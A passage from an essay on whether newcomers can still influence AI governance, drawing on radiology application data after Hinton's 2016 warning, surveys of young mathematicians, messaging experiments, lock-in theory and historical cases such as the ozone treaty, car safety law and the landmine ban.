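| Decisive moment | Probability | Useful years after two years of training | Useful years after six months of training |
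|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| In 5 years | 0.3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| In 20 years | 0.4 | 18 | 19.5 |
| Expected useful years | | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The expected figures come from multiplying each number of years by its probability and adding the results. For the longer training, that is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 18 = 8.1 years.

Now suppose that work counts five times as much if the decisive moment is only two years away. The total for the newcomer who trains for two years stays at 8.1, because in that case the training ends just as the moment arrives. The other newcomer's 1.5 years of work now count as 7.5, which raises the total from 9.6 to 11.4. A greater chance of a fast takeoff is therefore an argument for shorter training, not for staying out, which scores zero.

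The calculation assumes that both newcomers are equally good at the work. If two years of training made a person at least 41% more effective than six months did, the longer training would be better even with the fivefold weight. Much longer training could also be worthwhile. Someone who prepared for ten years would be useful only in the twenty-year case, for an expected four years. If that person is ten times as effective as a beginner, which is Todd's lower figure, those four years equal 40 years of a beginner's work. The right length of training is hard to determine and depends heavily on the job.

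The example scores staying out as zero only because it ignores what else a person might do with the time, such as working on malaria or raising children. Someone with a good alternative could reasonably prefer it. But timing alone is rarely a decisive reason to stay out. Even if the two-year case were certain, a newcomer who trained for six months would still have a year and a half to be useful.

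## Whether telling people it is too late keeps them out

No published study seems to have tested whether telling people it is too late to influence AI stops them from trying. To test this directly, researchers could take people considering work in AI governance, tell a random half that it is too late for newcomers, and count how many in each half apply for a job or course within a year. Without such a test, the best available evidence comes from partly similar cases.

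The most direct evidence comes from radiology. In 2016 a famous scientist publicly said that AI would make the profession obsolete and that nobody should train for it, and official records show how many people applied before and after. Experiments are the next best evidence. Participants read randomly assigned texts, but none of the texts told newcomers they were too late, and most of the experiments measured only opinions or small acts such as signing a petition. Surveys that ask people to predict their own careers are the weakest evidence, because people often don't do what they predict.

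### Radiologists after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run over the edge of a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Kawthalkar, then a third-year trainee, ignored the advice, and writes in *Should I have become a radiologist?* that few radiologists took AI seriously at the time.

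In the United States, new doctors apply for specialist training through a national matching system. Radiology was attracting few applicants before Hinton spoke. *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* (Shi, 2015) reports that 1,141 people applied for 999 posts in 2015, the fewest applicants in 15 years, and that a third of the training programmes had unfilled posts. By the 2017–18 cycle, the first to begin after Hinton's remark, applications were 38.8% higher than three years earlier, according to HealthExec. AuntMinnie's *Online forums rebound as interest in radiology heats up* describes research that found a similar recovery in students' visits to radiology forums during 2016–17. The researchers thought a better job market was the likely cause.

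Later figures come from the APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. A lower number in the last column means more competition for posts.

| Year of the match | Radiology posts | Posts per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 |

By these numbers, the number of applicants fell by about a tenth between 2018 and 2020, then rose roughly 30% by 2023. That year 5.9% of final-year students at American medical schools applied, the highest share since 2010, according to Radiology Business. If Hinton's warning caused any of the earlier dip, the effect had worn off by 2023, even though AI had become much better at reading scans by then.

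By RT Medical's count, the number of applicants has fallen again since 2023, dropping 14% from 2,014 to 1,741 in 2026. A general shortage of applicants doesn't explain this, because in the APDR's data the number of people applying to any specialty fell only about 2% over the same period. *2026 Main Residency Match® By the Numbers* (2026), from the NRMP, which runs the match, records 1.7% more registered applicants than in 2025.

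AI may be part of the reason, since the decline began soon after ChatGPT made AI's abilities widely known. But posts were also hardest to get in 2023, and students who watched the previous year's candidates fail had good reason to choose something else. In Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), the radiologist Francis Deng offered both explanations, and the application figures don't show how much each contributed.

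The decline has barely reduced the number of people entering the profession. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that programmes offered a record 1,478 posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology, and RT Medical reports that they filled 97.6%. When a field has more applicants than places, a warning can change who gets in without changing how many do. It may still do damage if it deters the best candidates, which the totals would not show.

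In Canada, too, the number of medical graduates applying to radiology showed no significant trend between 2010 and 2020.

Medical students' accounts suggest a larger effect. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education* cites a small Swiss survey in which 26% of the students who did not plan to become radiologists gave AI as one of their reasons. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 9.6% of 281 students surveyed said AI would make them change their choice of specialty, and another 33.8% said it might. RT Medical describes a survey of 401 Canadian students and residents in which only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their decision, but 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

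Students who cite AI as a reason to avoid radiology may never have intended to enter it, in which case the profession loses nobody. Three quarters of the 281 students said they would not choose radiology in any case. The belief that AI will replace radiologists is also quite common, yet training programmes have not emptied. *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, a survey of Palestinian medical students, found that 32.1% expected AI to replace radiologists within their lifetime.

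The people who ignored Hinton have done well. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training posts grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025 but the number of practising radiologists by only 12%, and that shortages are widespread. Hospitals would be even shorter of staff now if they had taken his advice.

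Radiology is an imperfect guide to AI governance, because a student who ignored the warning could expect high pay and a secure job. Someone considering leaving a career to work on AI policy has less to gain personally and might be easier to discourage. The case does show that a confident public statement from a leading expert is not enough to keep people out of a field they have other reasons to enter.

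### What young mathematicians expect to do

Mathematicians had a more serious reason for doubt in 2026, because AI was already solving famous problems. In October, three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey called *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned to survey only their own department, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers answered.

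*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of survey respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected a permanent post to be harder to get. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI published its hundreds of results on 6 October, so a later survey might have found even more pessimism. However, people upset about AI probably had more reason to fill in the form and pass it on.

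Romero thinks the survey shows a dying field, but warns that people's estimates of their own chance of staying may not match what they do. The survey also recorded only the direction in which those estimates changed, not the size of the change. Suppose every estimate that changed rose or fell by the same number of percentage points. The 70% figure is consistent with a change of 5 points, which would mean about 3 fewer people in every 100 staying in the field, and with a change of 40 points, which would mean about 24 fewer.

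Many young researchers would have left academia anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that across science and engineering, 53% of people leave academia at the end of their doctorate and only 30% ever get a permanent academic post. Young researchers also worry about things other than AI. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, describes a drop in the number who plan academic careers at a time when research funding and policy on international students are changing.

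The respondents' spending suggests that many had not given up. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked it, yet more than 60% of the users paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often out of a modest stipend. DeepTech attributes this to fear of falling behind in the competition to publish, which matters only to someone who still hopes for a career.

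They also seem to object as much to what the work is becoming as to arriving too late for it. More than half said they would rather leave than spend their careers explaining proofs that AI had found. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, followed by solving problems. They could feel this way even if universities promised them all jobs.

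However, a reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic. Graduate enrolment would settle whether telling people it is too late keeps them out, but Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* estimates that a fall could take five to seven years to show.

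### Experiments with discouraging messages

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that reading a pessimistic statement about AI reduces political activity. Such a drop would be expected if gloom about AI made people give up. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by an imaginary politician and others read nothing. The optimistic version said AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, the pessimistic version said they would destroy jobs and enrich a few technology tycoons, and the balanced version said either might happen.

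The researchers then asked whether participants would sign one of three petitions about AI on Change.org. Among those who had read nothing, 45% were willing. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, but it raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points.

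But nobody in the experiment was told that it was too late to protect workers. In the pessimistic version, the politician said things would go badly for workers unless the government protected them, and all three versions ended with the politician promising to act and describing a future in which every citizen could thrive.

The effects were also small and probably brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy preferences. About 43% of the full sample had said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. Stated intentions to change careers deserve even less trust, because changing careers is much harder than signing a petition.

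People who say it is too late to influence AI often mean that it is too late to prevent a catastrophe, and warning of catastrophe may itself be a poor way to get people involved. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children worked best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They are campaigners who recommend talking about everyday harms, so it would be useful for others to repeat the test. The study compared dangers, so it doesn't show how people respond when they are also told that nothing can be done.

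The closest thing to a fatalistic message about AI comes from an experiment on business decisions. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz gave about 500 Americans with management experience two short cases, one about using AI to hire staff and one about using it to approve loans (*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, 2020). In both, the AI treated men and women unequally, but less so than the human process it would replace. Between the two cases, a third of the participants read an article arguing that AI can never be free of bias, a third read one arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than people, and the rest read nothing.

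The fatalistic article lowered the managers' recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a typical manager from the middle of the group that read nothing to below about 61% of it. The article also made managers less likely to consider the human process when they could look at its record, so they tended to reject the fairer option without checking the alternative.

The article made the managers expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. It had mixed effects, none of them clearly negative, on whether they thought six months of engineering could fix the AI's bias, so pessimism about a fix does not explain why they rejected the AI. A newcomer to AI governance faces no comparable threat of lawsuits or bad publicity, so the drop in adoption may not carry over. The failure to look at alternatives seems more likely to carry over, because someone who has heard that a field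 is closed has little reason to find out which parts are still open. But the article was about bias, and the managers were deciding whether to use a technology. Some of the article's readers would say that turning the AI down was a way of governing it.

In a 2012 study, the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told participants about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Participants who read that the change would definitely happen supported it more than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would probably happen, but that officials might still vote it down, supported it less than the comparison group. People seem to accept a restriction when it is certain but resist it when it might still be stopped.

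This suggests that calling an outcome certain may discourage action more than calling it bad. Someone who hears that AI will probably take over most decisions might fight it, while someone who hears that it definitely will might start to see the advantages. But a speed limit is a minor matter, and people may not come to terms so easily with a prediction that they will lose their livelihood or their lives.

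Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether alarming messages paralyse people, and researchers have run larger experiments on this than on AI. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues published the largest in 2024, testing eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. A frightening account of climate change was the most effective at getting people to share information on social media, increasing sharing by about 12%. But none of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that earned donations for planting trees, and the frightening account was among those that made them do less.

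Encouraging news can also reduce motivation. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that people who read about progress in limiting carbon emissions worried less and were therefore less motivated to act themselves, which resembles Battiston's result for the optimistic statement. Like the AI experiments, these studies mostly compared good news with bad news, and bad news doesn't mean it is too late to act. The tree-planting result is the most worrying one for AI governance. Joining a field takes months of effort, so it is more like the tedious task than a click. A message that spreads well online could still reduce the number of people who do the work.

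### Deterrence without a declaration

People who already lead a field can keep others out without saying anything about whether it is too late. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared each scientist's specialities with similar ones whose leading figures had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

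Very few of the dead scientists had been able to block rivals directly, for instance by editing a journal or deciding on grants. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure on that person's own subject. Where the scientist's former collaborators controlled funding and journals, fewer outsiders came in even after the death. A death also changes other things, such as how much grant money is available to everyone else, so intimidation may not explain the whole 8%. Still, unlike the experiments, this evidence covers what people did over many years, and it suggests that newcomers respond to who holds the positions in a field.

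People have kept applying for jobs in AI safety while predictions that superintelligence is only a few years away have been prominent, as they have been since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In interviews published in 2026, hiring managers at AI safety organisations described receiving hundreds of applications for single roles, including 670 for one post in special projects. At least three of the experienced professionals interviewed had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field. Some people join because of short timelines. One web designer, for example, began volunteering after watching a video about *AI 2027*.

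Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort. The reasons that came up in the interviews were lack of money, months-long hiring processes, and unexplained rejections. These people had heard that the field urgently needed them, but its hiring practices discouraged them.

The application numbers are weak evidence on whether telling people it is too late keeps them out. AI makes it easy to send out many applications, so 670 applications may include far fewer serious candidates. Applications could also rise even if some people were deterred. For example, if publicity about AI doubled the number of interested people and talk of short timelines then put off a tenth of them, applications would still rise by 80%. Yearly figures from the same policy or research fellowship would help, but they too would count only those who applied. Researchers would have to ask people who considered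 applying and decided against it to learn who stayed away and why.

### What an honest speaker can say

In February 2026, a young researcher who loved mathematics and physics wrote to the blog Computational Complexity for advice. The letter, quoted in the post *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), describes models that seem to improve daily and a fear that "sooner rather than later they will render us useless". Suppose the person answering such a letter sincerely believes it is too late for mathematics or for influencing AI.

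The evidence that telling people it is too late discourages useful people is much too weak to justify keeping quiet. Hinton's warning had no lasting effect on applications, and pessimism about AI did not make people less willing to sign a petition. The letter-writer is also deciding how to spend several years, and would have good reason to feel cheated if they learned that the adviser had privately thought those years would be wasted.

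It is better to say exactly what one believes, which is usually less than "it is too late". Hinton combined a forecast about what AI would be able to do with advice about what other people should do. The advice assumed, among other things, that hospitals would adopt the technology quickly, that radiologists did little besides read scans, and that demand for scans would not grow much. His expertise in neural networks did not extend to these questions about hospitals. An honest speaker can be confident in the forecast but much less confident in the advice. It also helps to say which of the five meanings of "too late" one means, since a person who has missed the chance to train as a researcher may still be useful as an auditor.

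A speaker who is 90% confident that it is too late should say 90%, because the listener may want to work on the remaining 10% chance. If Laurin and her co-authors are right, rounding up to certainty also makes people stop resisting. Even a small effect could matter in a small field. If 1,000 capable people were about to join and an exaggerated warning put off 3% of them, the field would lose 30 people, which is also the number of unstaffed projects at METR. The 3% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the effect on careers.

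Some forecasts depend on what the audience does. An honest speaker who believes AI cannot be governed in time because too few people are working on verification or law would say that it will be too late unless more people join. Leaving out that condition gives listeners a reason to stay away, when the full forecast is a reason to join. A speaker who thinks no number of recruits would help should say so and explain why, so that listeners can check the reasoning.

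Advice about AI also goes out of date, and the person giving it can say so. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by a doctoral student in number theory, tells young mathematicians not to worry too much if they are reading it in March 2026, but warns later readers that the answer may have changed. Eight months later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

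## Why early choices can shut latecomers out

Newcomers who ignore claims that they are too late may still find that earlier choices have become very hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

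*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so much depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too.

Expectations can make this worse. Genus and Stirling give the example of electricity in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Planners who expect demand to grow build extra power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast comes true, and further expansion looks safer than switching to a different system.

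Collingridge thought trying to predict a new technology's effects was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo at little cost. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody considering the petrol car in 1908 could have known how much of it to buy. He also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908. AI is somewhere in between, since people predicted job losses and automated cyberattacks long before AI could cause either.

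### How small events can decide the winner

An early lead can become permanent when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it improves as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), showed that chance events can then commit an economy to one technology even if another would have been better.

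*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a model of how people choose between two technologies, A and B. Two kinds of people arrive in random order and in equal numbers, one naturally preferring A and the other B. Suppose this preference is worth ten points, and each earlier adopter of a technology makes it worth one point more. Once B is more than ten adopters ahead, even people who naturally prefer A choose B. Everyone chooses B from then on, so its lead keeps growing.

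Until then, the lead moves up and down as if by coin toss, and it takes 121 adopters on average before one technology is 11 adopters ahead. Weaker returns leave the choice open for much longer. If each adopter added only half a point, the necessary lead would be 21, which would take 441 adopters on average.

After that, the further B gets ahead, the larger the subsidy needed to rescue A. When B leads by 100 adopters, even people who like A do better with B by 90 points, so a subsidy must exceed 90 points to win them back. When B leads by 200, it must exceed 190. Arthur warns that a small subsidy achieves nothing and that a very large one may drive out the other technology.

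The model depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that returns keep rising. Arthur notes that if a technology stops improving with use, it and its rival can both survive. The second is that people choose one at a time. His example of lock-in is the side of the road people drive on, which no driver can safely change alone. But Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right on a single day in 1967, because its government could make everyone switch together.

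### The urn model

Mathematicians study the same process with an urn that holds one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 50 red and 50 white balls, adding a red one moves the share only to 50.5%. The first ball added therefore changes the share about 34 times as much as this later one.

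This urn settles at a random share because new balls have, on average, the same mix as the old ones. If 60% of the balls are red, for example, the next ball has a 60% chance of being red. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, so the share gradually stops moving. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, notes that the urn can settle at any ratio. At the start, all ratios are equally likely.

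An early lead in this urn is an advantage but doesn't shut anyone out. Even if the first draw is red, white has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the majority. The urn with 50 red and 50 white balls is much more predictable, with about a 95% chance that the final red share will be between 40% and 60%.

An urn produces a single winner only if a colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share of the balls. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses urns in which each colour's weight is its number of balls raised to some power. A colour's chance of being drawn is its weight divided by the total weight. The table shows an example with 60 red and 40 white balls.

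| Power | Chance that the next ball is red | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Both colours approach equal shares |
| 1 | 60% | The share settles at a random level |
| 2 | 69% | From some point on, every ball drawn has the same colour |

With a power of 2, the new balls are redder on average than the urn, so red's lead tends to grow. A power of 0.5 tends to shrink the lead because it makes the new balls less red on average than the urn. With any power above 1, a single colour eventually wins, but which one depends on chance.

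The early leader can still lose if a rival has stronger returns. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines cases in which the winner takes over unusually late. In these cases, if the eventual winner's returns are much stronger than the loser's, the loser typically wins most of the early draws and then suddenly stops winning. A late entrant whose method improves much faster than the established one may therefore have better prospects than its small share suggests.

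Page adds that an early choice can persist because it gets in the way of alternatives. During the Second World War, American wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer health benefits. Workers came to expect the benefits, and a health-care system grew up around employers' plans, which made it harder for later reformers to introduce other arrangements.

Nobody knows which urn AI governance resembles. Gottfried and Grosskinsky acknowledge that researchers can barely measure this kind of feedback in real systems. Still, in the urn models, self-reinforcement excludes latecomers only when it is strong.

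### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes gave a less mathematical account in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 book on the spread of electricity. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he argued that historians should study large technologies as systems that include both machines and organisations, such as banks and power companies. As a system grows, engineers train to run it, investors put money into it and managers build careers in it. They all then have reasons to keep it growing in the same direction. Hughes called this technological momentum.

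The lecture *Momentum* places Hughes's idea between the extreme views that technology determines how societies develop and that people can make whatever they please. Hughes thought people could tame technology. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he pointed to small-town councils in Victorian England that held up electrification for many years. But the industry was still young then, so the councils' success doesn't show that anyone could have stopped it once cities and factories depended on it.

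Momentum is harder to overcome than the lead in Arthur's model because the people involved can resist. A technology's users may not care which version they have, but an engineer whose skills would become worthless has a strong reason to oppose a change. But momentum also depends on continued support from investors, workers and governments, and newcomers can try to persuade them to withdraw it.

### The dispute over QWERTY

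The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985. In his 1983 paper, Arthur describes how Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and other manufacturers copied it. Arthur cites a report that a rival layout from 1932, the Dvorak keyboard, was 35% faster.

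In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at only 2.3% to 6.2%.

The size of Dvorak's advantage determines whether typists are trapped or have no good reason to switch. Suppose retraining takes a typist 100 hours. If Dvorak is 35% faster, the typist recovers that time after doing work that would have taken about 390 hours on the old keyboard. If it is 5% faster, the typist needs 2,100 hours of such work to break even, which many people would take years to do.

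Liebowitz and Margolis show that QWERTY is a poor example of a market choosing the wrong technology, but they don't show that latecomers can easily displace a standard. Nuclear power may be a better example. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011) quotes the economist Robin Cowan, who found that light-water reactors dominate the market even though people consider them inferior to other designs. The US Navy had developed them early for submarines, and they were well established by the time the alternatives were ready.

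In governance, who holds power matters as well as speed and cost. An early rule that lets AI companies test their own models might work about as well as the alternatives on average and still give those companies power that others want to take away. Showing that the rule is efficient would not address a newcomer's objection to that power.

### Why settled policies can change suddenly

Political scientists have found that even long-settled policies sometimes change quickly. For his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that public problems, specialists' proposals and political conditions usually develop separately. A policy window opens when the three come together, for instance when an accident draws attention to a problem, somebody has a workable solution and a new government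 wants to act.

Kingdon's policy windows are often short, so people who have already prepared a proposal have an advantage over those who start writing after an accident. Newcomers can do this without holding office. The windows also reopen, unlike the single closing window in some warnings about AI, so people who miss one can prepare for the next.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, a 1993 book by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains why such changes can be large. A small group of officials, companies and experts may control a policy for decades, partly by persuading everyone else that it is a technical matter. Outsiders can break that control by describing the issue differently or by taking it to a court, committee or state government that the group doesn't dominate. Attention then attracts more attention, and support for the old policy can collapse. In later work on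 the American federal budget, Baumgartner and Jones found that spending on most programmes changed very little from year to year but spending on a few changed enormously.

Self-reinforcement can therefore help latecomers once a policy starts to lose support. But these theories explain past openings much better than they predict the next one. They also concern policies, which governments can repeal, whereas some choices about technology have consequences that no government can undo.

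### What makes a choice reversible

Genus and Stirling list four features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. The largest AI data centres have all four. By contrast, a company can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. How reversible a choice is also depends on how many people would have to switch together, whether anyone has the authority to make them, and whether the old version can still cause harm after the decision changes.

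Technical standards are hard to change when their value comes from everyone using the same one. If AI agents from different companies communicate in one format, a company that switches to a better format on its own loses contact with the others. Software that translates between the two formats would let companies switch one at a time. A regulator could also set a date for everyone to change, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right.

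Liability rules, which decide who pays when AI causes harm, are formally easier to reverse. A legislature can change them for future cases by passing a law, and courts can overturn their own precedents. But firms will have bought insurance and designed products around the old rule, and those it protects will lobby to keep it. Newcomers therefore need more political power to change a rule the longer it has been in place.

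Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is permanent because once people have downloaded copies, no company or government can be sure of getting them all back. A developer that withholds weights can still release them at any time. Governments can change their policy on future releases, and older models matter less as better ones appear, though an old model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous.

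### The dilemma in a fast takeoff

Collingridge's dilemma leaves some room for action if people learn about a technology's harms well before it becomes too hard to change. Suppose the harms become clear after five years and the technology becomes entrenched after 15. A government that needs two years to pass a law could fail several times and still pass one in time. If both happened ten times as fast, the harms would become clear after six months and the technology would be entrenched after 18 months, so the same government would pass its law a year too late.

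Even in a fast takeoff, some kinds of lock-in would probably lag behind AI progress. Hospitals and courts that had not yet reorganised around AI could still choose how to do so. But within those 18 months, a company could release the weights of a dangerous model, or gain a lead that its rivals and its government could not overcome.

Collingridge's remedy would also work less well, because correcting mistakes takes time. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle, since rivals pursue the same path and stop exploring others. Croy thinks a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon. AI companies that fear losing to a rival can make the same argument, but their mistakes would be much harder for everyone else to reverse than a mistake in the moon race.

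Governments could do some of the slow work in advance by passing a law now that takes effect only if an agreed measure, such as the pace of research inside AI companies, rises above a set level. The two years of lawmaking would then come before the harm, though legislators would have to choose the level while they still knew little about what it should be.

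## What latecomers achieved in earlier technologies

Latecomers have sometimes changed technologies that companies and armies had used for decades. How much they achieved depends on whether influence means getting a government, court or standards body to adopt the rule they wanted, changing how the technology's makers and users then behave, or reducing the harm. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and harder to credit to a newcomer, because more other causes contribute to it.

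A rule can fail to change anyone's conduct. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code that discouraged rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most of the well-informed people interviewed in four high-income countries said the code had led to no significant policy change in their country.

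### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators in the early 1930s and into spray cans after the Second World War. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who had recently finished his doctorate, were new to atmospheric science when they began studying what happens to CFCs in the air. In June 1974 they published a paper arguing that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

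The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the danger a year later (WMO, 2025). The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the paper. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but later amendments turned the cut into a ban.

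Every country has since ratified the protocol, and *Lessons for COP30* reports that it has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The harm is falling much more slowly, because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates may be revised in the next four-yearly assessment, which is due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

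Judging the protocol by a single year's ozone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Steinbrecht (2026) notes that the fall in these chemicals has had relatively little effect on ozone's year-to-year variation, and WMO (2025) attributes the low ozone loss in 2024 partly to natural variation. By WMO's dates, Antarctic ozone will recover 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

### Ralph Nader and car safety

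Cars were common in the United States by the 1920s. Ralph Nader published his first article on unsafe car design in 1959, a year after he finished law school. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that manufacturers knew how to protect people in crashes but chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised for this at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars.

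The law came about nine months after Nader's book but more than seven years after his article. Others had already done much of the work when he arrived. Doctors and engineers had been making similar arguments for longer than he had, and a Senate committee had started hearings on car safety before the book appeared. General Motors then brought him far more publicity than he could have paid for.

Manufacturers had to change their cars within a few years. Deaths per 100 million miles traveled fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had been falling for decades before the law, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to Nader and Congress. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Manufacturers would have added some of that technology anyway.

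### The ban on landmines

Armies laid millions of anti-personnel mines in the Second World War. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision, and in 1996 they agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every willing government to sign a ban in Ottawa at the end of 1997. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries did so, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and took effect in March 1999 (Mines Action Canada, *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, 2025). The mine-clearance charity MAG says the treaty also inspired a similar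 one on cluster munitions in 2008.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the countries that did changed their conduct a great deal. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts 94 members that have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Its list of countries that make mines, or have not ruled out making them, is down to 12, and only four of those appear to be actively producing or developing them.

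The casualty figures are less encouraging. Common Dreams counts 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to the 2025 report, or roughly 6,400 a year. The 2022 report recorded just over 4,700, according to the United Nations, but the number for 2025 was 6,929 (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)), which is above the average since the treaty took effect.

But Myanmar and Syria, neither of which joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 casualties. The count also includes casualties from other explosives left over from wars, and in 2024 improvised mines injured or killed more people than factory-made ones. The treaty did little about leftover explosives or improvised mines. It may have prevented the harm that 55 million more mines would have done, but nobody can measure that harm.

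The ban has also proved reversible. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all near Russia, have left the treaty. Ukraine says it has suspended its participation, although the treaty does not allow suspension. ABC News reports that 162 countries remain bound by it.

### A law student and a data agreement

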